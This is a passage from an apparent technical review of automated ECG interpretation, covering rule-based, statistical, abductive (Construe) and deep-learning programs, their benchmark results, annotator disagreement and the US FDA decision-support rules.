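By Corabian's figures, the two statistical programs had a median total accuracy of 76.6%, about the same as the cardiologists, and the seven rule-based programs had 69.3%. The CSE project also tested programs that read the vectorcardiogram, a recording from three leads at right angles to one another. On these recordings, the statistical programs scored 73.4% and the rule-based programs 65.4%. The Hannover program took part in both comparisons, so together they included only three statistical programs: Hannover, Leuven and one from Pipberger's project.

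The investigators warned that the study's design might have favoured the statistical programs. Kors had already raised this concern about a pilot study of 250 ECGs, because almost all the patients had a single disease. Bayes' rule, as these programs used it, assumes that each patient has exactly one of the listed diagnoses. Each combination of diseases must therefore be listed as a separate diagnosis, with enough patients to estimate its measurements. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of diseases.

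For this reason statistical programs kept to a short list of categories, which according to Kors were typically normal, three kinds of hypertrophy (left, right and both) and three kinds of infarction (anterior, inferior and mixed). The CSE study scored the same seven categories. Only 31 of its 1,220 patients had both an infarction and hypertrophy. The study excluded ECGs with major conduction defects and did not score rhythm diagnoses, so a rule-based program got no credit for covering bundle branch block or atrial fibrillation, which hospital staff see every day.

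Statistical programs also had an advantage because developers had mostly fitted them to ECGs from patients whose diagnoses had been confirmed by other means, the same kind of evidence that the CSE study used as its reference. Rule-based programs were designed to imitate cardiologists, so Kors thought they could be no more accurate than cardiologists. This part of the statistical programs' advantage seems fair, because a hospital that wants to find old infarctions has good reason to use a program fitted to patients who are known to have had them. The CSE results are reasonable evidence that fitted classifiers beat written criteria on a short list of mostly single diseases, but we can infer little from them about the rest of what an ECG program has to report.

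Corabian lists further weaknesses. The investigators had not selected the patients at random. The cardiologists knew the composition of the database, which may have helped them. Each program's developers translated its statements into the study's common codes, which could have introduced bias.

### When cardiologists' readings are the reference

Kors relates the argument over accuracy to a disagreement about what an ECG program is for. Clinical evidence is the right reference if the program should use everything known about the patient to reach a diagnosis, but cardiologists' readings of the trace are the right reference if it should report what the trace shows and leave the doctor to combine that with everything else.

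Changing the reference can turn a correct answer into an error. A patient may have had an inferior infarction but now have Q waves that look normal. A program that reports a normal ECG is wrong when judged by clinical evidence but right when judged by cardiologists' readings. Those readings would also count a statistical program as wrong if it detected the infarction from a subtle combination of measurements. A rule-based program that copied the cardiologists perfectly would score 100% against their readings, so no statistical program could score higher.

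Many findings can only be checked against cardiologists' readings, because the ECG itself defines them. First-degree AV block, for example, is defined by the PR interval on the ECG, so an autopsy or blood test can't confirm it. The same is true of most disorders of rhythm and conduction, which make up much of what these programs report. But when the CSE cardiologists read 125 of the ECGs twice, they reproduced their own diagnoses between 76.8% and 90.4% of the time, according to Corabian. Kors reports that the cardiologists' combined readings were more accurate than any single cardiologist or program, and recommends testing programs against both clinical evidence and a panel's combined opinion.

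### Deep networks against GE's 12SL

Recent studies mostly compare a deep network with 12SL, a rule-based program that GE sells under the Marquette name. In *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation*, Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues (2021) made this comparison at the Mayo Clinic. They developed their network on nearly 2.5 million of the clinic's ECGs, and it could report 66 diagnostic codes covering rhythm, conduction, enlarged chambers, reduced blood supply and pacemakers. One part of the network extracted features from the raw signal, and another turned them into a sequence of codes that read like a cardiologist's report.

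The researchers then picked 500 other ECGs at random, each from a different patient, and collected three interpretations of each: 12SL's, the network's, and the final reading by a cardiologist with access to the patient's clinical information. All three were identical for 205 ECGs, which the researchers counted as needing no changes. Three heart-rhythm specialists judged the interpretations of the other 295 without knowing their source. The table gives the average of their judgements over all 500 ECGs.

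| Source of interpretation | No change needed (%) | Minor edits (%) | Major edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12SL | 63.9 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| Deep network | 70.5 | 21.3 | 8.2 |
| Cardiologist's final reading | 74.5 | 19.5 | 6.0 |

On the 295 ECGs where the interpretations differed, the specialists wanted major edits to about 23% of 12SL's readings, 14% of the network's and 10% of the cardiologists'. All three specialists rejected more readings from 12SL than from the network. The gap between the network and the cardiologists was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

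The specialists often disagreed about which readings were bad. One wanted major edits to 2.8% of the cardiologists' final readings, and another wanted them for 10.6%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.50 for 12SL, 0.37 for the network and 0.22 for the final readings. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the ranking of 12SL below the network probably holds, because all three specialists ranked 12SL lower.

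A bigger reservation is that the network had learned from Mayo readings how Mayo cardiologists describe an ECG, while GE wrote 12SL for hospitals everywhere. Wording affected the scores. If the trace showed right bundle branch block, for instance, "bundle branch block" counted as an error that needed revision because it was not specific enough. The network also learned when to add phrases such as "cannot rule out", something Kashou and colleagues say nobody can derive from the signal. Some of its advantage may therefore come from matching Mayo's style.

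In *Validation of an Automated Artificial Intelligence System for 12-lead ECG Interpretation*, a summary from the developer of another network, Herman and Demolder report a test on a separate set of ECGs. The network did better than 12SL on 13 of 20 diagnoses and was not inferior on the other seven. This is some evidence that a network can keep its advantage on ECGs that were not used to build it, though it comes from a company with a product to sell.

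The installed program, 12SL, has also been updated. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 of its reports with the versions that physicians signed at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The physicians had changed 31.3% of them, close to the 36% that needed some edit in the Mayo study. The share rose from 42.2% in 2011–12 to a peak of 47.6% in 2015–16, then fell to 18.4% in 2023, when nearly all the ECGs went through the newest version of the program. However, the edit rate depends on how closely doctors check as well as on how good the program is. The Mayo ECGs dated from 2007 to 2017, so the network may have less of an advantage over the current version of 12SL than it had in that study.

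Physicians at Cedars-Sinai deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the reports in which 12SL had included it, and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%. Unlike the 1991 CSE study, the Cedars-Sinai study had no independent evidence of who had suffered an infarction. Some of the deleted diagnoses may have been correct, because the median cardiologist in the CSE study missed more than a quarter of inferior infarctions.

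The training data for learned programs has also changed since 1991. The statistical programs in the CSE study learned mostly from confirmed diagnoses, while the Mayo network learned from cardiologists' readings, as the people who wrote decision trees had. It matches those readings more closely than 12SL does and covers far more than the seven categories of the statistical programs. But where cardiologists consistently misread a trace in the same way, the network has probably learned their mistake, and a test with cardiologists as judges would not reveal it. Its list of codes also doesn't give a doctor any criterion to check, such as the width of a Q wave in two leads.

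### The American exemption for reviewable software

US law appears at first to favor programs that doctors can check. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The exemption covers software that makes recommendations to health professionals and lets them "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. A rule-based program that prints its criteria seems to fit this description well.

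However, the same provision excludes software intended to analyse "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system". The current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), classes both the ECG waveform and the QRS complex as patterns, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software that measures repeated complexes, or detects the heart rate, an arrhythmia or a structural abnormality from them, therefore remains a device.

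The guidance also states that isolated measurements, such as routine vital signs at a clinic visit, generally do not form a pattern. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes this as a clarification of the 2022 version rather than a real change. The clarification is unlikely to help a program that works from a ten-second ECG.

A program that measures the PR interval and compares it with 200 ms is therefore a device, just as a deep network is. Printing the measurement, the threshold and the rule doesn't exempt it, because software must meet every condition of the exemption, and one condition is that it not analyze medical signals. Its maker must meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which can include clearance or approval before sale.

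KARDIO might have been treated differently, because a person described the ECG to it. Under the guidance, exempt software may analyse medical information, which includes an ECG report that a health professional has annotated with an abnormal rhythm. A modern KARDIO could plausibly qualify if it took such a description, listed the possible arrhythmias and explained why it had excluded the others, at least for patients who did not need urgent treatment. If its makers connected it to an ECG analyser, as the KARDIO team planned, the part that read the signal would be a device.

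Urgency matters because people under time pressure are more likely to accept a machine's suggestion without examining it. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Faruq and Deoras of the FDA give the example of software that looks for heart attacks using laboratory results and the changes that ECG reports note in the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. This software is a device, even though it doesn't read the signal itself, because it gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision.

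Even where the exemption applies, it does not require written rules. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, along with the relevant facts about the patient, so that a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. Faruq and Deoras mention machine learning as one method such an account might describe. The maker of a learned classifier could supply all of this without enabling a doctor to trace how the program reached a particular diagnosis.

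## Construe: reading an ECG by forming and testing hypotheses

Construe, a program from the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain, works directly from the ECG trace and records its reasoning. KARDIO could explain its diagnoses but needed a person to describe the ECG, while commercial programs read the trace but seldom printed their reasons. Construe looks for the events in the heart that best explain the signal, and it can replace an explanation when it finds a better one.

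This way of reasoning is called abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Teijeiro and Félix (2016), in *On the adoption of abductive reasoning for time series interpretation*, illustrate it with a rule that a patient with a sudden fast heart rate and falling blood pressure is in shock from loss of blood. Under abduction, "loss of blood" is a conjecture about the patient's body, rather than only a name for the two signs occurring together, as it would be under deduction. The conjecture predicts further signs, such as pale skin, dizziness or thirst, and a doctor who doesn't find them can reconsider it.

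### The case against chains of classifiers

ECG programs often find the QRS complexes first, then label each beat, then name the rhythm, with each stage accepting the previous stage's output. Teijeiro and Félix argue that this carries early errors into later stages. In one of their examples, a standard detector marks two extra beats in a noisy stretch of a normal recording. The later stages in such a program can't reject those beats, so they may well report an arrhythmia. Construe explains all the other marks with a single normal rhythm and leaves those two unexplained.

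Detectors also miss beats. In another recording, the eighth beat's amplitude is so low that the detector misses it. Construe has already explained the first seven beats as a normal rhythm, so it can predict when the eighth should come and search that part of the signal again with different criteria.

*Construe* (Teijeiro and Félix, 2020) describes a harder case, in which the patient has ventricular bigeminy. In this rhythm, an early beat from the ventricles follows every normal one. The early beats are wide but low in amplitude, and the detector finds only the first of them. A chain of classifiers would report one early beat and then a slow heart rate, because the detector missed half the remaining beats. The Construe program hypothesizes bigeminy from the first early beat, then looks for the others where that rhythm would put them.

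Teijeiro and Félix also object that a standard classifier must assign every input to one of its known classes. If those classes are mutually exclusive, it needs a separate class for each combination of disorders, as the statistical programs of 1991 did. They show a home recording with irregular beats. Many programs would label it atrial fibrillation because they use only the spacing between beats. Construe interprets it as a slow normal rhythm with one early beat, then six beats of trigeminy (an early beat after every two normal ones), then another early beat. This interpretation requires more hypotheses, but it accounts for some small P waves, which fibrillating atria do not produce.

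### What a learned classifier could also do

The argument that early errors carry into later stages applies to programs built as a chain, and many learned programs no longer are. Ribeiro and colleagues' network, for example, has no separate beat detector whose mistakes could affect its output. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence while keeping a memory of what came before, can use the surrounding rhythm to classify a doubtful beat. The Construe team added a recurrent network to its program a year later.

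A learned classifier doesn't have to choose a single class either. Ribeiro and colleagues' network can report two conditions at once, or none. Teijeiro and Félix acknowledge that some classifiers can withhold a classification when an input is close to the boundary between two classes, and that novelty detectors can flag an input unlike anything in the training data. But these methods do not usually identify which part of the signal remains unexplained. In Ribeiro and colleagues' network, low scores for all six conditions do not distinguish a healthy patient from one with some other condition.

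Construe's way of showing what it cannot explain is more useful to a clinician because it points to particular beats. But it leaves evidence unexplained only when none of its patterns fits. The eleven rhythm patterns that Teijeiro and Félix list include atrial fibrillation but not atrial flutter, a fast and often regular rhythm of the atria. A regular run of flutter could presumably fit the pattern for tachycardia, and the program would then report the wrong rhythm and leave no beats unexplained.

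A well-trained network might therefore find the faint eighth beat as reliably as Construe does, but it would not show a conclusion it had reached and later withdrawn, or the reason for withdrawing it. Construe shows both, which makes it easier to oversee, whether or not it is also more accurate.

### Observables, patterns and grammars

Construe's knowledge base consists of observables and the patterns that connect them. An observable is a kind of event that shows up in the signal, such as a P wave. Its definition includes the bodily process that produces it (activation of the atria), the attributes to measure (such as amplitude), and a beginning and an end. An observation is one such event with values for its attributes and times, for example a P wave of 0.17 millivolts that lasts from 12 minutes 16.977 seconds to 12 minutes 17.094 seconds.

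An abstraction pattern connects a hypothesis to the evidence for it. Teijeiro and Félix write it as

P = ⟨h, M, C, Θ⟩

Here h is the hypothesis, M is the set of findings that would support it, C is a set of constraints on their timing and values, and Θ is a procedure for calculating the attributes of the new observation. For a normal heartbeat, the findings are a P wave, a QRS complex and a T wave, and the constraints are limits of the kind found in an ECG handbook:

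| Interval | Limits (ms) |
|---|---|
| Duration of the P wave | 50–120 |
| Start of P wave to start of QRS complex | 100–210 |
| Duration of the QRS complex | 50–150 |
| End of QRS complex to start of T wave | 80–120 |
| Start of QRS complex to end of T wave | at most 520 |

Some findings serve only as context. For instance, the pattern for a T wave requires an earlier QRS complex, but the T-wave hypothesis explains only the later wave.

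A rhythm can last for a few beats or for thousands, so a pattern with a fixed number of findings cannot describe it. Construe therefore builds its patterns from grammars, which are rules for generating sequences of any length. The grammar for ventricular bigeminy can be written NV(NV)⁺, meaning a normal beat (N) and an early ventricular beat (V), followed by at least one more such pair. Each time the program adds a beat to the sequence, it also adds limits on when that beat can occur. For instance, every V must come between 200 and 800 ms after the N before it.

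In the ECG version, the observables form three levels. The lowest contains deflections, which are stretches of signal where heart muscle could have caused the voltage change. The middle level contains the P, QRS and T waves, and the top level contains the rhythms. A hypothesis at one level becomes evidence for the next. A rhythm hypothesis can also change the levels below it. For example, when the program hypothesizes bigeminy, it searches the signal again for beats it missed.

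### A heartbeat in four kinds of step

In a small example from Teijeiro and Félix, the program starts with a P wave from 0.300 to 0.403 seconds and a QRS complex from 0.463 to 0.549 seconds, but no marked T wave.

The program begins with the P wave and looks for a hypothesis that could explain it. This step, called *abduce*, here produces the hypothesis of a normal heartbeat. The next step, *deduce*, works out what else a normal heartbeat requires. A QRS complex must start between 0.400 and 0.510 seconds, according to the limits in the table. The program then checks whether an existing observation fits. It finds a QRS complex that starts at 0.463 seconds and adds it to the hypothesis. This step, called *subsume*, avoids creating a new hypothesis for every piece of evidence.

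The program then deduces that the T wave must start between 0.629 and 0.669 seconds and end by 0.983 seconds. (Some of the paper's printed limits are slightly wider than its constraints imply.) No observation fits, so the program uses the remaining step, *predict*, conjecturing a T wave and looking for evidence of it. The T-wave pattern requires an earlier QRS complex, which the program already has, and a wave whose steepest slope is at most 70% of the QRS complex's. The program searches the raw signal in the predicted window and finds such a wave. The normal heartbeat hypothesis now explains all the observations.

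If the search had found nothing, this hypothesis would have stayed incomplete and the program would have needed another. The program can also leave an observation unexplained and move on.

A cardiologist can check this reasoning by measuring the ECG trace, because the prediction gives a 40 ms window in which the T wave must begin. But the result depends on the limits that someone wrote into the pattern. The pattern above would reject a heartbeat whose T wave began 130 ms after the QRS complex. For labelling beats, the team used a more permissive version, which allows up to 250 ms and accepts a beat without a visible P wave or T wave.

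### Choosing between explanations

Most recordings allow many interpretations, so the program needs a way to rank them. It compares their covering ratios first:

covering ratio = observations explained ÷ observations that need explaining

If two interpretations have the same covering ratio, the program chooses the one with fewer hypotheses. Suppose three regular beats are enough to establish a rhythm and the recording has nine. One rhythm of nine beats explains the same evidence as three separate rhythms of three beats, so the program chooses the single rhythm. Because the program compares covering ratios first, it rejected atrial fibrillation in the home recording above, which was the simpler explanation but left P waves unexplained.

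Finding the best interpretation by these standards is NP-hard. Teijeiro and Félix prove this by showing that any set-covering problem can be rewritten as an interpretation problem. In set covering, we have overlapping groups of items and want the fewest groups that together contain every item. The items become observations, and each group becomes the set of observations that one hypothesis could explain. A fast method for all interpretation problems would therefore give us a fast method for all set-covering problems, which nobody has found.

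Construe uses an approximate search. In each round it takes the most promising partial interpretations, twelve by default in the published software, and extends each by one step. It stops at the first interpretation that explains everything. If it finds none, it returns the one with the highest covering ratio, using the number of hypotheses to break ties. The covering ratio of a partial interpretation can be a poor guide to how much it will eventually explain, so a clinician may see a worse explanation than the program's knowledge could support.

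Even the approximate search is slow. According to the documentation for the published code, *Construe*, adding the rhythm level increases the computation by several orders of magnitude. Users can set a time limit, but this usually makes the results somewhat worse.

### Asking why the program rejected a diagnosis

Construe builds a tree of the interpretations it explores. A user can trace the final answer back to the start of the search and trace each hypothesis down to the waves that support it. To find out why the program rejected another diagnosis, the user follows the branch where that diagnosis appeared. The rejected diagnosis may have broken one of the time limits or explained fewer observations than the accepted one.

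A doctor reading the home recording could ask why the program had not reported atrial fibrillation. The tree would show that this hypothesis left the small P waves unexplained, and the doctor could then look for them on the trace. If the apparent P waves turned out to be noise, the doctor would have found the program's mistake. A doctor could ask a similar question with KARDIO, but it could only compare a diagnosis with the doctor's own description of the ECG.

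Teijeiro and Félix set the number of interpretations that Construe extends in each round to the largest number of hypotheses that could explain any one kind of observation, so that every plausible interpretation can be explored. They suggest that asking about rejected hypotheses could help developers build and refine the knowledge base. The published software includes a clickable version of the tree for short ECG fragments, which according to the documentation is meant for understanding the algorithm, not for production use.

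### Labelling beats in the MIT-BIH database

Programs that label heartbeats are usually tested on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a set of 48 half-hour recordings from 47 patients. A Boston hospital made the recordings between 1975 and 1979, and at least two cardiologists labelled every beat. The most important labels are for ectopic beats, which start outside the heart's normal pacemaker. Ventricular ectopic beats start in the ventricles and usually have an unusual shape. Supraventricular ones start in the atria or the AV node and look much like normal beats, so a program has to recognise them mainly by their timing.

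In *Heartbeat classification using abstract features from the abductive interpretation of the ECG*, Teijeiro, Félix and colleagues used Construe to describe each recording, then grouped similar QRS complexes and applied written rules to each group. The rules use five features: heart rate, width of the QRS complex, electrical axis, presence of a P wave, and place in the rhythm. One rule labels a group as supraventricular ectopic beats if the beats come early and their QRS complexes are narrower than 80 ms. A handful of such rules labelled more than 84% of the beats. The program compared each remaining group with the patient's own normal beats.

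Other researchers mostly follow a protocol that Philip de Chazal and colleagues published in 2004. It leaves out four recordings with pacemaker beats and uses 22 of the rest for training (DS1) and the other 22 for testing (DS2). The table shows results on DS2. "Assisted" methods need an expert to label some beats from each new patient.

| Method | Ventricular: sensitivity (%) | Ventricular: positive predictive value (%) | Supraventricular: sensitivity (%) | Supraventricular: positive predictive value (%) |
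|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construe, automatic | 94.6 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 84.0 |
| Llamedo, automatic | 89 | 87 | 79 | 46 |
| Zhang, automatic | 85.5 | 92.8 | 79.1 | 36.0 |
| De Chazal 2004, automatic | 77.7 | 81.9 | 75.9 | 38.5 |
| Llamedo, assisted | 93 | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| De Chazal 2014, assisted | 93.4 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 62.5 |
| De Chazal 2006, assisted | 94.3 | 96.2 | 87.7 | 47.0 |
| Kiranyaz, assisted | 95.0 | 89.5 | 64.6 | 62.1 |

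Construe beat every automatic method on all four measures, and only Llamedo's assisted method did better overall. The gain was largest for supraventricular beats. Each of the other automatic methods was wrong more than half the time when it reported such a beat, while Construe was wrong about one time in six. Teijeiro and colleagues attribute this gain to the rhythm level, where Construe first identifies the rhythm and then checks whether the beat came early for that rhythm. A program that uses only the intervals on either side of a beat has trouble when the whole rhythm is irregular.

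The results in the table are not fully comparable. Construe needed no training set, and its developers tried to avoid thresholds tuned to the database, but they had no untouched test set. Several examples in their papers come from DS2 recordings, so they had seen at least some of the test data and could have adjusted the rules to it. Escape beats, which come late when the normal pacemaker fails to fire, were also handled differently. Construe's developers counted them as supraventricular, while de Chazal's protocol counts them as normal. This difference affects about a tenth of the supraventricular beats in DS2. Like its competitors, Construe started from the beat positions that cardiologists had marked, which a hospital monitor would not have.

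The published counts also show that a program allowed to reject evidence can discard real beats. Construe discarded 131 of the 49,712 correctly marked beats in DS2, or about 0.3%, but the rate was 1.1% for ventricular ectopic beats and 0.2% for normal ones. In one recording, it interpreted the rhythm as atrial fibrillation and a ventricular beat as a T wave. The team attributes this to the program's preference for simple explanations. An unusual beat is harder to fit into a simple rhythm, so the beats most at risk of being discarded include some that doctors most want to see.

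### Learned methods on the same recordings

*Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026) collects results from learned classifiers that kept the DS1 and DS2 recordings separate. It reports an index that sums the four measures in the table above, written as fractions, so a perfect classifier scores 4. Construe's published results give 3.63 by the same formula.

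| Method | Index |
|---|---|
| Construe | 3.63 |
| Ensemble of support vector machines | 3.16 |
| Least-squares support vector machine | 2.83 |
| Mommen and colleagues' best logic gate network | 2.77 |
| Deep convolutional network | 2.69 |
| Spiking network with a convolutional network | 2.66 |

Support vector machines are statistical classifiers that fit a boundary between classes, and the other learned methods are kinds of neural network. The list is short and does not show the best that learning can do. Mommen and colleagues designed their networks for devices such as pacemakers, where battery life matters. The networks therefore need only a few thousand operations per beat and use one of the two leads, while Construe uses both leads and far more computing. Even so, the difference in results is large, especially on supraventricular beats. The best of the networks for these beats found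 34% of them and Construe found 87%, with both teams counting escape beats the same way.

Many papers report much higher figures, but on easier tests. If researchers divide the beats at random, beats from the same patient end up in both the training and the test set, and a network can learn what that patient's heartbeats look like. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that scored 98.3% accuracy on a 70:30 split and 92.1% on new patients. This drop is large, given that a program that called every beat normal would score about 89%. Random splits are still in use, such as the 70:30 split of the same database that *ECG-LDC* (2026) describes. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) reports sensitivities mostly in the high nineties, but for a different set of labels that includes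 atrial fibrillation and noise, so its results can't be compared with Construe's.

Written rules did well here, whereas fitted classifiers did better in the European comparison of 1991. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. DS1 has 22 recordings and, by Silva and colleagues' count, only 944 supraventricular ectopic beats. A network has to learn from those beats what an early beat looks like in any patient, while a cardiologist can write down the definition. We can infer little from 22 recordings about how Construe would compare with a network trained on millions of ECGs, such as Ribeiro and colleagues'.

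### The 2017 PhysioNet Challenge

PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings, and the Computing in Cardiology conference set researchers a problem each year. In 2017 it was to detect atrial fibrillation with a cheap handheld device. According to *Supervised SVM Transfer Learning for Modality-Specific Artefact Detection in ECG*, volunteers recorded a single-lead ECG by holding an electrode in each hand for 9 to 60 seconds. The organisers released 8,528 labelled recordings for training and kept 3,658 as a hidden test set. The labels were normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm and noise, and the score was the average F1 for the first three.

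In *Arrhythmia Classification from the Abductive Interpretation of Short Single-Lead ECG Records*, Teijeiro, García and colleagues (2017) ran Construe on each recording and turned Construe's description into 79 features, such as the median PR interval and the share of beats with a P wave. They gave these features to boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A recurrent network processed the features of each beat in sequence, and another classifier combined the two outputs. The entry scored 0.83 and tied for first among 75 teams.

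A rule-based system could not compete with the learned classifiers at making the final decision, even after the team worked out some of the labelling criteria. They had expected that simple rules could make this decision if the criteria were known. They think the learned classifiers also corrected some of Construe's mistakes. The Challenge is therefore good evidence that written knowledge can help a program describe a noisy signal, but evidence against using rules for the final diagnosis.

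The combination is also less transparent than Construe alone. A doctor can still check whether the PR interval is 230 ms, but can't follow how the boosted trees and the recurrent network weighted it relative to the other features. The team calls the result notably interpretable because the features are meaningful, but the decision is much less interpretable than the features.

### Changing the labels

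The organisers had given no criteria beyond the names of the four classes, of which "other rhythm" was the vaguest, and a single expert had labelled the training recordings in one pass. Because Construe's features have medical meanings, Teijeiro, García and colleagues (2018), in *Abductive reasoning as the basis to reproduce expert criteria*, could plot each feature by label to see what the expert had apparently treated as abnormal. Recordings with a median RR interval below about 600 ms or above 1,200 ms were usually labelled "other rhythm", as were those with a QRS complex wider than 110 ms. A PR interval above 220 ms was also associated with that label, but less clearly.

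The team also found recordings whose labels broke these criteria. The expert had labelled some ventricular beats as normal, a case of atrial flutter as atrial fibrillation, and a normal recording as "other rhythm". The team used their classifier's errors to choose which recordings to check, and changed 197 labels, about 2% of the training set.

A learned classifier could have shown which labels to check on its own. In *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms*, researchers asked outside cardiologists to check recordings from the same Challenge for which an AI system's output differed from the label. Construe's features also gave the team a reason to question a label. They could say that a recording labelled normal had a QRS complex wider than 110 ms, and another expert could agree or object. This is one of the few cases where explicit knowledge demonstrably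 helped people find errors, although the labelling expert made the errors and the program's developers found them.

The relabelling makes it hard to tell how much each part of the entry contributed to its score of 0.83. The entry combined Construe's descriptions, learned classifiers and cleaner training labels, and the team does not report how it would have scored on the hidden test with the original training labels. A neural network trained on the corrected labels might have improved too. The relabelling did not directly inflate the score, because the team had no control over the hidden test labels.

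The follow-up round is harder to interpret. During the Challenge, the organisers had up to eight experts relabel part of the hidden test set, concentrating on recordings to which the best programs gave different labels. The share of recordings labelled "other rhythm" fell by about a third. Teijeiro and colleagues saw this in the organisers' published statistics, guessed how the criteria had changed and relabelled 747 training recordings to match. They no longer labelled a recording "other rhythm" just because it had a wide QRS complex or a long PR interval. They also relabelled some apparent ventricular tachycardias as noise, because they thought it implausible that someone holding the device would have one.

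They also changed Construe to accept a normal rhythm and stop looking for alternatives if the beats came regularly at 50 to 110 per minute. The team concedes that this could hide important abnormalities, but says that shape often doesn't distinguish ectopic beats from noise on a single lead. They cut the number of summary features to 42 as well. With all these changes, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.85.

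Some of that gain probably came from closer agreement with the people who labelled the test rather than from better diagnosis. A patient with a wide QRS complex has the same conduction problem whichever label the organisers prefer. The team's cross-validation on relabelled training recordings gave 0.89, but that figure is less trustworthy than 0.85 because the developers had helped with the relabelling. *Enhanced detection* left the relabelling to outside cardiologists and tested its system against both the old and new labels.

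Experts disagree even on simpler questions. In *Supervised SVM Transfer Learning*, four people judged whether they could confidently pick out every beat in 5,334 Challenge recordings, and all four agreed on only 3,857. In *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care*, six annotators labelled hospital ECGs for atrial fibrillation, and the median agreement between pairs, after allowing for chance, was only 0.49. With labels this inconsistent, a difference of 0.02 between two programs may not mean much. Teijeiro and colleagues argue that shared guidelines, two or three experts and a few hundred recordings would be enough to raise the F1 score above 0.9, but they had not yet tried this.

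### Knowledge, probability and clinicians

Teijeiro and Félix consider the amount of expert knowledge that Construe needs an important limitation. A person has to write each pattern and its time limits, and the ECG knowledge base has no patterns for infarction or hypertrophy, two of the main subjects of the 1991 comparison. Teijeiro and Félix suggest that machine learning could adjust the time limits to each patient or discover new patterns.

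Construe also doesn't use probabilities. A hypothesis is either consistent with the evidence or not, and the program will consider any consistent hypothesis, however unusual. If a rare rhythm and a common one explain the same observations with the same number of hypotheses, the ranking doesn't favour the common one. Unlike the statistical programs, Construe gives the clinician no estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Teijeiro and Félix expect that adding such estimates would improve the explanations and speed up the search.

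Construe is traceable by design, but none of the team's papers from 2016 to 2020 reports testing its explanations with clinicians. In the last of these papers, Teijeiro and Félix call explainability a key advantage for gaining experts' trust, but report no measurements of trust or of errors caught. The independent users they mention were genetics researchers who ran Construe on tens of thousands of ECGs to extract measurements. This use shows that the software can handle varied recordings.

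## Textbook rules against a neural network on 24 ECG diagnoses

The 2020 PhysioNet Challenge was broader than the 2017 one, in which Construe's developers tied for first. Each program had to find any of 27 diagnoses on a standard twelve-lead ECG. A team from Italy and Bulgaria entered both a set of textbook rules and a deep network. *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* (Bortolan, Christov and Simova, 2021) compares the two. The comparison is unusually direct because the same people built both systems and the organisers scored both on the same hidden recordings.

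### The recordings and the score

Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues report in *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* that the organisers gathered 66,361 recordings from four countries and released 43,101 with labels for training. They kept 6,630 for validation, on which each team could try up to ten entries, and 16,630 for the final test. The validation recordings came from two sources, in China and the US state of Georgia, that had also supplied training data. The final test used another 6,630 recordings from those sources and 10,000 from an unnamed American institution that had supplied no training data. *ECG-Mamba* (2025) describes experiments on a later collection of 88,253 recordings that includes the 2020 data.

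The organisers treated three pairs of near-identical labels as one, which left 24 diagnoses. Their cardiologists gave each combination of true and reported diagnosis a reward between 0 and 1. If the patient has atrial fibrillation, for instance, reporting it earns 1, reporting atrial flutter earns 0.5 because the treatment is similar, and reporting a normal rhythm earns 0.2. The scoring program adds up the rewards for a recording and divides them by the number of different diagnoses in the label and the answer together. An answer of "flutter" for this patient therefore earns 0.25, and an answer of "fibrillation and flutter" earns 0.75. The final score is

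score = (S − S₀) ÷ (S₁ − S₀)

where S is the program's total, S₀ is the total for always reporting a normal rhythm, and S₁ is the total for perfect answers. A score of 0.4 thus means that the program got 40% of the way from always answering "normal" to being right every time. It does not mean that 40% of its answers were right.

### Rules and pictures

Both systems began by filtering the signal, finding the QRS complexes and averaging the regular beats into one representative beat. The rule-based system then measured that beat and the rhythm, and applied if-then rules that the team took from a cardiologist and a textbook. For example, it reported left bundle branch block if the QRS complex lasted more than 120 ms and the waves met three conditions on their shape. A second version made slight use of the training recordings, mainly to separate atrial fibrillation from flutter.

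The team published rules for 21 of the 24 diagnoses. The published rules omit abnormal Q waves, abnormal T waves, and slow conduction in the ventricles that fits no specific type of block. This gap is substantial because about one in six validation recordings had the label for abnormal T waves.

For the network, the team turned each ECG into a scalogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and colour showing the strength of each frequency at each moment. They then retrained GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, to give a score for each of the 24 diagnoses. They used 16,002 of the training recordings, leaving out many with common diagnoses so that these would not swamp the rare ones.

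### The scores, and a better set of rules

On the validation set, the rules scored 0.325 and the best network 0.426. The team submitted five versions of the network, and even the weakest scored 0.400. The rules needed about 35 minutes of computing, and the best network needed 1,664 minutes (nearly 28 hours). Most of the network's time probably went to training, which a hospital using the finished network would not have to repeat.

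Neither system was a strong example of its kind. Bortolan and colleagues had hardly tuned the rules, and they think considerable further work could make the rules more accurate. Their network finished 12th of the 41 ranked teams. *Classification of Cardiac Abnormalities From ECG Signals Using SE-ResNet*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, describes the third-place networks, which scored 0.682 on the same validation set.

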